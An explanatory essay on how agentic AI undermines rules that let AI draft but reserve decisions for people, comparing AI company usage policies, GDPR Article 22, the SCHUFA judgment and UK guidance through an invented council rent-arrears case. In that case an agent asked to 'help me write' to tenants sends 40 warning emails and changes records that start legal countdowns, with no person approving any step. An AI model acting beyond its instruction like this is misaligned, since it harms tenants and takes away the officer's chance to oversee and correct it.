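# Why rules that let AI draft but not decide break down when AI agents can act

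## What changes when an AI system can use tools

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to answer a person's typed requests, and the person decides what to do with each reply. An AI agent uses the same kind of model to pursue a task over several steps, calling tools and reacting to what they return. These tools are pieces of software that might search a mailbox, change a record or run a command.

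Many workplace rules on AI suit chatbots better than agents. They let staff use AI freely to prepare material but reserve the decision, or the final act, for a person. AI companies' usage policies and several laws contain similar rules. These rules depend on a model's text having no effect until a person acts on it, but a model with tools can act directly.

AI agents increasingly use tools that let them act. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) catalogued 177,436 publicly available agent tools and separated those that only read or analyse data from those that change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Tools that change something accounted for 27% of use in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures show what people installed, not what their agents did. About 90% of the downloads were for software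 development, so the trend is better evidence about programmers than about, say, a council office.

### The agent loop

The model receives the user's instruction along with a list of tools from the developer, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. It then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Software outside the model reads the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model uses the updated conversation to produce its next output, and the cycle repeats until an output contains no tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for OpenAI's coding agent and notes that a single user request could set off hundreds of tool calls.

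According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, the model "never runs anything on its own". It therefore responds to both "write this email" and "send this email" by producing text. For the first request, the text is the email itself, which appears in the chat window, while for the second it is a short block containing the name of a sending tool, an address and a message. The email goes out only if the code that receives the block sends it.

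OpenAI's *Function calling*, another developer guide, includes a sample program whose email function prints the address and message on the developer's screen, sends nothing, and returns the status "sent". The model gets the same result it would get from a working mail server. If a developer later connects a real server, the same tool call will send an email without any change to the model or the user's instruction.

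This is why reading an agent's reply is a weak way to check its work. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, while its closing message only reports that the work is complete. Some tools don't give even the developer a chance to intervene. Anthropic runs web searches and certain code on its own servers, and these operations have usually finished before the developer's application receives any record of them.

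### An invented case: rent arrears at a housing office

Councils already use AI on rent arrears. Camden Council's *RentSense AI Tool Pilot* describes a system that analyses tenants' rent transactions and gives staff a prioritised list of cases to contact. The fictional case that follows goes much further.

A council housing officer has 40 tenants who appear to be more than four weeks behind on their rent. She asks an AI system, "Help me write to the tenants who are behind." Two of the 40 should not get the standard letter. One agreed a repayment plan by email last week. The other has paid in full, but the finance team credited the money to a neighbour's account.

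With a chatbot, she gets a template, takes out a sentence that sounds like a threat of eviction, and opens the accounts one at a time to fill in the amounts. She remembers the repayment plan and drops that tenant from the list. The second tenant has six years of full payments and then a sudden gap, so she phones before sending a letter. She sends 38 letters and notes each one in the tenant's record. On a busier day she might have missed both problems, but to fill in the amounts she had to open the accounts where they were visible.

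Now the office replaces the chatbot with an agent, and she types the same sentence. The agent can use her mailbox, the tenant records and a script runner, which runs code the model writes.

| Tool call, in order | Result | What the officer did at this point with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the tenant records for accounts more than four weeks behind | 40 accounts | Opened each account and saw its payment history |
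| 2. Search the mailbox for those tenants' names | The first 100 of 212 messages, without the one about the repayment plan | Recalled or looked up recent contact |
| 3. Run a script that fills in a letter for each account | 40 letters | Edited the wording and chose who should get it |
| 4. Send the letters, with one call per tenant | 40 emails delivered | Pressed send |
| 5. Change each record to "warning issued" | 40 records changed, each starting a 14-day countdown to a referral to the legal team | Recorded the contact and so started the countdown herself |

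The agent then reports that it has written to the 40 tenants and updated their records. The officer has acted once, when she typed the request, and her next chance to act is when she reads the report. No step looks reckless. "Help me write to" can mean composing a letter or sending one, and she never had to specify which when she used the chatbot.

The officer's job has changed as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) observes that a basic chatbot gives its user one output per query to judge, while an agent generates intermediate actions and outputs faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. The person who wants the task done also has to supervise it. Here, the officer would have to check a truncated mailbox search that she doesn't know took place.

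### Why the draft-versus-decide rule made sense

The rule worked in the chatbot version, and it is easy to teach. Bath and North East Somerset Council's *Use of AI Technologies* explains it to residents in a few lines: staff use Microsoft's Copilot to draft letters, an officer checks every output before the council shares or uses it, and trained officers make all the decisions. A new employee can follow the rule without knowing anything about language models, and a tenant can understand it.

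The rule also settles who must answer for a mistake. The City of Edinburgh Council's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy* (Brown, 2026) makes council officers responsible for final decisions, which they cannot delegate to AI. Officers must confirm that AI output is accurate and appropriate before they rely on or release it. If a letter is wrong, the tenant can complain about the officer responsible, who can't blame the software.

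The rule that AI may draft but not decide worked in practice mostly because a chatbot could only produce text in a chat window. A chatbot's letter had no effect until somebody copied it out. Even an officer who had never read the policy had to choose a recipient and press send, and a bad draft did no harm if everyone ignored it. The rule held even when people were fairly careless, because the technology enforced its most important part, which was that a person had to take the final step.

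When AI could only draft, a person had to act on the draft, but she did not have to exercise judgement. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that people sometimes rely on automated output instead of looking for information themselves. An officer could paste a draft into an email without reading it, but she had to paste each letter herself, which limited her speed and gave her another chance each time to notice a problem.

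Guidance that covers agents has started to make exceptions to human approval. Microsoft's *Decide when Copilot or an agent is the right tool* generally has AI draft and a person review and approve before use, but it lets agents send routine reminders while people monitor the outcomes "as needed". It also tells people to write, review and approve external communications that carry legal risk. A letter about rent arrears is arguably both a routine reminder and a communication with legal risk. Edinburgh's policy has a related difficulty. It keeps every final decision in an officer's hands, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's definition of agentic AI as systems that plan, decide and act with minimal human intervention.

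### What meaningful human authority requires

A person has meaningful authority over an agent's act when they know what is about to happen, can refuse or change it, have time to do so, and in practice catch what they would object to, so pressing a button isn't enough on its own.

Much of the working definition comes from Sterz and colleagues, who argue that an overseer needs four things to be effective: causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive, which a dull enough job can make impossible. The working definition omits intentions, because no permission setting or approval screen can supply them, and adds a test of results.

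A reviewer needs to know the work at the level of detail where the error occurs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) explains that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one action. It therefore distinguishes between approving a plan, confirming a transaction and inspecting a finished product, each of which gives the reviewer a different view of the work. Our officer could carefully read and approve "write to the tenants in arrears" and learn nothing about the misdirected payment.

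The power to change the outcome must be real, so Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A subtler example would be a "cancel" button in the housing office that stopped the emails but not the record changes. The tenants would receive no warning, and the countdown to a legal referral would still run.

Above all, agents reduce the time people have to intervene. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) ties meaningful oversight to people's ability to monitor agents in real time and override them, and notes that this becomes difficult when agents work at superhuman speed and scale. An agent can send forty emails in a few seconds, so an officer who watches the screen throughout and has a working stop button may still be too late to stop most of them.

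Detection differs because it is a result that somebody has to measure. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They add that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and whether the available interventions work. The housing office could test this with little effort by slipping a few letters it knows to be wrong into a batch and counting how many the officer stops. If she approves them all, she has little real authority over the letters, even though they need her approval.

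This standard need not demand perfection. Sterz and colleagues ask only that the overseer know enough to achieve the purpose of the oversight. For the housing office, the sensible comparison is the same officer working with a chatbot, who would also have missed some things.

Without these conditions, naming a responsible person works against that person. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) discusses the legal scholar Fink's warning that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge", absorbing blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. Under a policy like Edinburgh's, the officer in the agent version is still accountable for 40 letters, including two bad ones she had no practical way to stop.

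### Permission, approval and logging

Organisations that want to restore some of this authority can intervene before the AI acts, as it acts, or afterwards. The controls for each stage are easy to group together as "oversight", but they fail in different ways.

A permission is a technical limit that applies before an agent acts. It restricts the tools, data and operations the agent can use, whatever its instructions. If the office lets the agent create unsent drafts but gives it no access to the sending function, step 4 in the table cannot happen, even if the officer has gone to lunch. But a permission allows or blocks deserved and mistaken warnings alike. Someone also has to set it deliberately, because agents often inherit the permissions of the person using them, as Stanford University's *Responsible Agentic AI* warns. An agent that inherited the officer's permissions could send email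 and edit records, which the office lets her do because it trusted her judgement about when to do so.

With an approval step, the software pauses before it acts and shows the proposed tool call to a person, who accepts or rejects it. That person can stop one letter and allow the next to be sent, provided that the screen shows enough to tell them apart and the person actually looks.

An audit log helps after an agent has acted, because it records what the agent did, under whose authority, and who approved it. With a good log, the office can find the two tenants, apologise and cancel their countdowns, but it cannot unsend the emails. *AI Agents Under EU Law* separates review after the fact from intervention while an action is under way, and calls for confirmation before high-impact actions when an agent's acts are irreversible.

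The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), provides useful terms for the first two controls. An agent's "action-space" is what it can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Its "autonomy" is how far it can decide its own steps, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An office can change one without the other. It could let an agent with read-only access run unattended overnight, or give an agent full access to the mailbox but require a person to approve every message.

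The distinction also affects who has to implement safeguards. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools, requires the servers that provide tools to implement access controls. It only recommends that the applications using those tools ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and keep logs. The Model Context Protocol (2024) specification divided these duties the same way. A housing office could therefore buy an agent that follows the standard's mandatory rules but sends all 40 letters without asking for confirmation.

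## How AI companies' usage policies draw the line

An agent also comes with rules from the company that makes its model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a usage policy that reserves some high-stakes work for people. These rules can apply to more parties than the buyer expects. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers developers, companies that use Claude through a cloud provider, and the end users of any product with Claude inside. If a council bought an arrears agent that runs on Claude, the policy would bind both the council and the agent's seller.

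### OpenAI's move from "decisions" to "actions"

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October 2025, prohibited the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The policies listed 13 such areas, including housing, employment, credit and essential government services.

The prohibition in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026, covers high-stakes "actions". These now include transactions, submissions and "other steps" as well as decisions, if they materially affect someone's safety, rights, access to essential services or other important interests. The listed areas are nearly the same as before, but "such as" now introduces them, so the rule can also apply in areas that OpenAI did not name.

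The old wording let a customer separate a decision from the work that follows it. Suppose a housing manager decides to pursue every tenant who owes more than a certain amount, and an agent then emails them, changes their records and files court forms. The agent has arguably decided nothing. That argument no longer helps under the new wording, because whether a step counts depends on its effect on the tenant, not on who made the decision. A court form is a submission and a refund is a transaction. This matters when a person makes a sound decision but the agent applies it to the wrong account.

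OpenAI's changelog describes the revision as a clarification of its requirements for high-stakes uses, so the company may think the 2025 text already covered such steps. A customer would have struggled to infer this from the word "decisions".

OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (July 2025) gave guidance on a version of the chatbot that could carry out tasks. It prohibited automated decisions in sensitive domains "without human involvement" and, as a separate item, automating "actions like stock trading or other investment transactions". So OpenAI had seen that an agent's actions might need their own rule, but it wrote one only for investments. In housing, credit and employment, the guidance covered only decisions, even though the product was designed to act. The investment rule was also stricter than the current 2026 policy, which allows high-stakes transactions if a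 person reviews them. The earlier rule made no exception for human involvement.

"Review" is a stricter requirement than "involvement", which could mean only typing the request. But OpenAI doesn't define "review" or specify in its policy who must do it, what they must look at, or whether they must do it before the action takes effect. Our housing officer might read each letter before it is sent, approve a one-line plan to write to everyone in arrears, or go through a list of sent letters the next morning. An office could call any of these human review, although the last happens too late to stop a letter.

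OpenAI's policy is more specific about advice. Anyone who offers others an AI tool for tailored advice that requires a licence needs "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". "Appropriate" is vague, but the rule does identify the kind of person who must be involved, whereas apparently anyone can review a high-stakes action.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes the safeguards on "dots", agents that run continuously. Users give a dot goals and define what it may do on its own, and a separate check runs before it acts. OpenAI's usage policy does not settle whether a limit someone set last month, or a check by another AI model, would count as human review of today's action.

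### Anthropic's rule for recommendations

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026, eight days before OpenAI's, and replaced a version from September 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the two Anthropic versions and found that seven broad categories of high-risk use had become 11 named areas, plus six categories of physical action.

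Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" any recommendation Claude produces in a high-risk area before anyone delivers it as advice or uses it to implement a decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, the training or experience to evaluate that kind of output, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. The reviewer remains responsible for the result. Whoever receives the advice or is the subject of the decision must also be told that AI helped produce it.

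Anthropic's policy covers most of what OpenAI's leaves open. It sets requirements for the timing of the review, the reviewer's competence and the reviewer's power to change the outcome, all of which are part of meaningful human authority. But it does not define "meaningfully" or ask customers to check whether their reviewers catch mistakes, so a qualified officer who approves 40 recommendations in two minutes might believe she has complied.

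Housing covers approving, denying or ranking an application to rent or buy, terminating a tenancy, and initiating eviction or foreclosure. Several of these are actions, and Anthropic brings them under the rule by treating them as things Claude might recommend. This works well when Claude gives an officer a list of tenants to evict and waits. But an agent that picks a tenant and files the eviction claim in one run never presents a recommendation for anyone to review. The sensible reading is that the customer has broken the rule by letting the agent implement a decision without the required review, but customers have to infer this.

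#### What Anthropic excludes

Anthropic requires a qualified reviewer for high-risk recommendations, but exempts internal drafting, research, summaries and analysis unless they are the recommendation finally delivered. This rule, which lets AI draft but not decide, is easy to apply to a chatbot. If Claude summarises a tenant's payment history for an officer, the summary is internal analysis. But an agent can write the same summary and then use it to choose which tenants to refer for eviction. Whether the summary was internal depends on what the agent does next, which may still be unknown when it writes the summary.

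Another exclusion covers "carrying out a decision a person has already made" and cases where Claude mechanically applies a fixed rule or calculation and "exercises no judgment about the individual". Without such an exclusion, a person who had properly decided to end a tenancy would need a second review before Claude could fill in the form. Ordinary software has applied fixed rules for decades, and it would be odd to treat a calculation as riskier because Claude ran it.

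The exclusion doesn't specify how much a person must have decided. The condition about judgement clearly applies to fixed rules, but the grammar leaves it unclear whether it also applies to carrying out a person's decision. If it doesn't, an agent could decide a good deal for itself and still be "carrying out" somebody's decision. A manager who decides to reduce arrears has made a decision, as has one who decides to end the tenancy at a particular address, but only the second has judged anyone's case.

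Where the law permits, Anthropic also waives human review for four kinds of decisions that are "wholly favorable" to the person: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit or service. A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions does not qualify.

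The exclusion probably exists because, if an agent wrongly pays a claim, the insurer bears the loss and can correct the error, while the claimant doesn't go without money they need. It also lets an organisation approve requests faster and save its reviewers for refusals. Recipients still face some risk, since they may later have to repay a benefit they should not have received. Approving a rental application is not among the four, perhaps because accepting one applicant usually means rejecting another.

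#### Robots get detailed rules, email gets one sentence

Anthropic's controls are most concrete where Claude operates hardware. These hardware controls apply when equipment acts on the model's output without human approval and could, for instance, drive through a shared space, strike somebody or give a patient a drug. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Limits on variables such as speed, force and dose must come from the equipment or a controller that works independently of the model.

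No comparable list exists for an agent that acts through software. Anthropic makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply with its policy, including when those agents act through "tools, browsers, or connected systems". Cornelißen (2026) concludes in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that a company cannot excuse itself by saying the agent acted on its own. But the clause leaves the choice of controls to users. If an agent emails the wrong tenant, the user is responsible whether or not anyone could have stopped the message.

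Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives customers more detail, listing examples of misuse such as covert tracking, phishing, fake accounts and installing malware. Nearly all the examples are things a malicious user might want an agent to do. A well-meaning office that wants to know when a person should approve an action will find no help in the list.

#### How the rule reached its present form

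An early version of Anthropic's rule covered text. Businesses that used its models to provide legal, medical or financial advice had to have a qualified professional review any content before it reached consumers.

The version that took effect on 15 September 2025 kept much of this approach. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that the high-risk requirements applied when the model's outputs were "consumer-facing", not to dealings between businesses. The accompanying disclosure rule, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), covered outputs that individuals or consumers saw directly and required a notice at least at the start of each session.

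That left a gap. If Claude ranked rental applicants for a housing officer, only the officer would see the ranking, and the applicants it affected would never be in a session where a notice could appear. The 2026 policy instead applies to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, regardless of who sees the output. The applicants must be told about the AI because the decision concerns them.

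One change, however, relaxed the policy. Rijo notes that the 2025 version treated automatically generated content for outside publication as high-risk, requiring human review and disclosure, and that the 2026 version drops it from the list. Together, the revisions shift human review away from published text and towards judgements about individuals.

Anthropic presents most of its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) as clarification. It explains that Claude had "taken on longer, more independent work" over the previous year and that the new examples show how existing rules apply. It describes the controls on autonomous physical actions, however, as an addition.

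### Google and Microsoft

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (last modified December 2024) takes a third approach. In high-risk domains such as housing and social welfare, it prohibits automated decisions that have a "material detrimental impact" on someone's rights unless a human supervises them.

Google's rule differs in two ways. It restricts only detrimental decisions, which leaves all favorable ones unrestricted, while Anthropic makes an allowance for only four kinds. It also requires "supervision", which suggests someone who oversees a process and may never look at an individual case. An officer with a dashboard and a stop button could plausibly be supervising an agent that sends letters all day.

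The clause is also oddly placed in a list of the kinds of content that users may not generate or distribute, so Google literally prohibits *content* that makes automated decisions. The policy fits a rule about decisions into an older view of AI as a source of text.

Microsoft's workplace guide, which generally has AI draft and people approve, is advice for employees and doesn't have the force of a usage policy. But it is the only one of these texts with a method for sorting tasks. Microsoft suggests breaking a workflow into steps and asking whether each step follows the same pattern every time, what happens if the output is wrong, how easily someone would spot the mistake, and how much speed matters.

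The third question suits agents especially well. A reviewer can easily catch a wrong name in a letter, but not an error caused by an email the agent missed, because the letter still looks correct. Microsoft recommends that people lead the checking or handle the task manually where errors could be subtle. It also says a person might need to do the task if there is no time for review, which is a good answer to the claim that some work is too urgent to check.

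### Testing the rules on "deal with arrears over two months"

Suppose the housing officer gives her agent a broader instruction: "Deal with arrears over two months." As before, the agent can send warning letters and start the countdown to a legal referral, but now it can also file an eviction claim when the countdown ends. The policies do not mention this case, so the table gives the most natural reading of each.

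| Text | Sending a warning letter | Starting the countdown | Filing an eviction claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Probably no review, because sending is not deciding | Arguable | Needs review, unless the officer's instruction was the decision |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Needs review if the letter materially affects the tenant | Probably needs review | Needs review |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Probably no review for a simple warning | Needs review if this amounts to initiating eviction | Needs review, unless a person has already decided to evict this tenant |
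| Google, December 2024 | Probably no supervision | Arguable | Needs supervision if the agent made the decision |
| Microsoft, workplace guide | Monitoring for a routine reminder, human approval if there is legal risk | A person should lead, because a mistake would be hard to spot | A person should lead |

Three of the five rows depend on whether the agent is carrying out a decision or making one. The officer has decided that arrears over two months deserve attention, but not what should happen to any particular tenant. "Deal with" could mean a friendly reminder, an offer of a repayment plan or a court claim, and the agent has to choose between them for each household. It even has to interpret the threshold, because a tenant who has owed £30 since the spring is more than two months late but owes far less than two months' rent.

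So the agent is making decisions, and the office would be stretching Anthropic's exclusion if it relied on her instruction to let the agent file eviction claims. It would have a better case if she had written, "Send the standard reminder to every tenant whose balance is above two months' rent," because the agent can apply that fixed rule without making a judgement about any tenant.

The better instruction would not protect the tenant whose payment the finance team credited to a neighbour. The agent would apply the rule correctly to a wrong balance and send the reminder. Anthropic's exclusion deals with the risk that a model will judge someone badly, but it does little about bad records, which an officer might notice while carrying out her own decision by hand. An ordinary mail merge would make the same mistake, though, and no one expects a qualified professional to approve each of its letters.

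OpenAI's current wording handles that tenant's case better. If the office went on to file a claim against them, a human would have to review the filing, however precisely the officer had worded her instruction. But the rule also requires review where it adds little, such as for a form that only records what a manager decided an hour earlier after reading the file. And because OpenAI doesn't define review, the office could still satisfy the wording by having someone glance at the filing.

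Google's rule is the easiest to satisfy. The officer can argue that she made the decision, that a warning does not materially harm anyone's rights, and that she was supervising anyway. Each argument has some merit, but together they would let the agent process all 40 accounts without a person opening any of them.

### Why the companies keep their rules general

OpenAI's usage policies were once much more specific. Its changelog records "detailed case-by-case requirements" in March 2021, and developers had to wait for the company to approve their applications. In October 2022, OpenAI dropped the approval requirement and moved to what it called an outcomes-based approach. A month later, it stopped requiring developers to register applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring. By October 2025, it had a single set of policies for all its products.

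The company's stated reasons are that people use its systems in new ways every day, that it wants to avoid rules that are "overly restrictive", and that its policies do not replace legal or professional duties. Anthropic gives similar reasons. It calls its policy a "living document", expects to revise it as the technology and its risks change, and tells customers to follow local law where that law conflicts with the policy or is stricter. It also focuses on how people use Claude, without excluding whole industries. Microsoft says that where a customer draws the line is "a judgment call" that depends on the organisation's context and tolerance for risk.

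Much of this is reasonable, because the same model may serve a hospital, a games studio and a council, and a detailed procedure that suits one would be useless to the others. The model's supplier also can't easily tell whether a council officer read a letter before releasing it, since that happens in the council's office and often in someone else's software.

General rules also allow exceptions that the public text doesn't spell out. OpenAI can exempt specific partners case by case, Anthropic can tailor restrictions in contracts with certain government customers, and Google can make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. A tenant who reads the published policy therefore can't be sure that the housing office is bound by the same rules.

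The drawback is that the customer decides, at least at first, whether its instruction counted as a decision and its glance as a review. The companies can penalise a wrong judgement later. Rijo points out that Anthropic used to act when it learned of a violation and can now act when it suspects one, with responses ranging from a warning to termination. Any of these would come after the letters had gone out. More immediately, Cornelißen says, a client or a company's own lawyers can now cite the explicit wording against a product team.

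The need for general rules doesn't fully explain why software actions get so little detail. Anthropic's rules for physical actions cover equipment as different as surgical tools, delivery robots and factory presses, yet they require a working stop control, a safe state and limits that the model cannot override. A policy could require the same of an agent that sends email. A person would be able to halt the batch, emails would stay unsent if the connection dropped, and the agent could not exceed an hourly limit.

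## How the law separates support for a decision from the decision

Usage policies bind the companies and customers that accept them, but data protection law applies to a housing office whatever its supplier's terms. That law contains a much older version of the rule that AI may draft but not decide. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. The European Union adopted a more general version in 1995 and later replaced it with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

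Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Cancelling a contract or refusing a benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's examples of decisions with similar effects are online recruitment with no human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

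An exception applies if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Because of the word "solely", a company could try to avoid the rule by having an employee confirm whatever the software produces. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2017 with guidelines that, Rijo notes, require meaningful human involvement and rule out "a token review". That left the harder case of one company's software evaluating a person and another company's employee making the decision.

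### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and it supplies the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong.

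SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The data protection regulator in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a score could itself be a decision under Article 22. The Court of Justice answered on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. Noguera (2024) explains in an introductory note that the judgment mattered to business because a bank employee had made the final decision, and companies had generally assumed that this last human step kept them outside Article 22.

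The court applied three conditions. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the term, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring did. Third, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. For this condition, the court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that the score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

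The court wanted to close a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory act, OQ could not demand that SCHUFA explain the logic behind it, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The lender would owe her an explanation, but lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates a score.

The court read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception covered it, and the court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether a German statute on scoring did so. In a separate case in February 2025, the court also limited the use of trade secrecy. According to Rijo, an organisation that wants to withhold part of an explanation must now submit its trade secrecy claim to a regulator or court.

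### When an officer adopts nearly every draft

Suppose the housing office stops its agent from sending anything. The agent now reads each account, recommends which tenants to refer to the legal team, and prepares the paperwork. The officer approves 39 of its 40 recommendations. Formally, the agent drafts and she decides, but SCHUFA made much the same argument about its scores and lost. If she draws strongly on the recommendations, a court could treat them as the decisions. Noguera thinks the ruling will probably affect other sectors, including housing.

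The comparison is inexact because the court was worried about a case with three parties, in which neither of the two companies would be responsible. A council that runs the agent and employs the officer is responsible for both, so the tenant knows whom to ask. A court might skip the SCHUFA reasoning and ask only whether the officer's review was token.

A high approval rate also doesn't prove that she relied on the agent. If 39 of the recommendations were right, a careful officer who opened every account would approve the same 39. The office would need other evidence, such as what she read before approving and whether she has ever changed a recommendation.

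The SCHUFA ruling should matter much less when an agent only drafts the wording. If the officer has chosen the tenants herself, an agent that writes their letters has not assessed anyone, even if she accepts every sentence. An office should therefore worry much more when staff adopt nearly all of an agent's choices about people than when they adopt nearly all of its wording.

### UK law no longer reserves the decision for a person

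The SCHUFA judgment came after the UK had left the EU, so it does not bind British courts. British law has since moved further from EU law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026).

Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use "special category" data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Article 22C lists safeguards, and Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

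The main change is that UK law now generally permits significant automated decisions with safeguards, whereas EU law prohibits them unless an exception applies. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it, and give them a way to contest it and obtain human intervention. A British housing office can therefore let an agent decide if it gives tenants these rights. But an officer who would have spotted an error beforehand protects a tenant facing eviction better than a right to contest the decision afterwards.

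Special category data, such as health information, could easily bring a housing agent under the stricter rules. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, allows organisations to use such data in an automated decision only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law provides a basis and there is also a substantial public interest. An agent that searches a mailbox for a tenant's name may well find an email explaining that she missed her rent because she was in hospital. The housing office needs one of those justifications if the agent takes the email into account, but the agent will probably treat her worse if it ignores the email.

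### The Commissioner's test for human involvement

The draft guidance of 31 March 2026 uses "decision" broadly to cover a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. Software that only applies a rule a human has already set is not making a decision. The ICO's example is a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. But a lettings platform makes a decision if it analyses someone's rental history, payments and behaviour and then blocks a lease.

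By this test, an instruction to send a standard reminder when a balance exceeds a fixed amount is close to the card rule, but the instruction "Deal with arrears over two months" makes the agent more like the lettings platform.

When software does make a significant decision, the office must provide the safeguards unless a human is meaningfully involved. The ICO's criteria, which it describes as non-exhaustive, are that the person should:

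- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. If an officer reads only four of the agent's 40 recommendations, the other 36 remain unreviewed, however well she chose the sample. Approving all 40 from a one-page summary would probably not be enough either, because she would not have considered the facts of each case.

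The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement. By the same reasoning, instructing an agent shouldn't count, because the officer doesn't yet know what result it will produce for any tenant.

One example in the guidance closely resembles our chatbot case. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO considers this meaningful human involvement. If an agent flagged the employee and sent the warning itself, the manager would no longer review the data or make the decision.

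It is less clear whether a rent warning is significant enough to trigger the rules. A friendly reminder probably isn't. A warning that starts a 14-day countdown to legal action might be, because the guidance lists access to housing among the effects to consider. The same decision can also be trivial for one person and serious for another, so the ICO advises applying the safeguards to everyone unless the office can reliably tell these people apart.

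A recent Dutch case turned partly on the lack of prior human review. In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 and its duty to inform drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software could suspend drivers automatically for suspected fraud or low ratings. The regulator's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

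Suspending an account is an act as well as a decision, so the case suggests that Article 22 can apply to an agent that acts on its own judgement of a person. Enforcement can be slow, however. The fine came about four years after the end of the period investigated, 2018 to 2022, and Uber said it would appeal.

#### Whether the guidance is final

The British guidance still appears to be in draft. Consultation on ICO (2026) closed on 29 May, with a final version to follow. On 13 November, the ICO's report on AI in online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

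A new body, the Information Commission, replaced the ICO as regulator on 30 September, according to the government's announcement, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The regulator has asked for evidence on agents by 20 November, on topics including security, logging and who is legally responsible for the data. The answers will inform a statutory code, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). For now, the five criteria are the best public indication of what the regulator expects, but an office that relies on them should be ready for changes.

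### Employers who thought their tools only helped

Organisations can misjudge whether their automated tools support decisions or make them. The ICO studied automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, using evidence from more than 30 employers. Its key finding was that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean* adds that employers did not realise they were making automated decisions, or know which safeguards they therefore needed.

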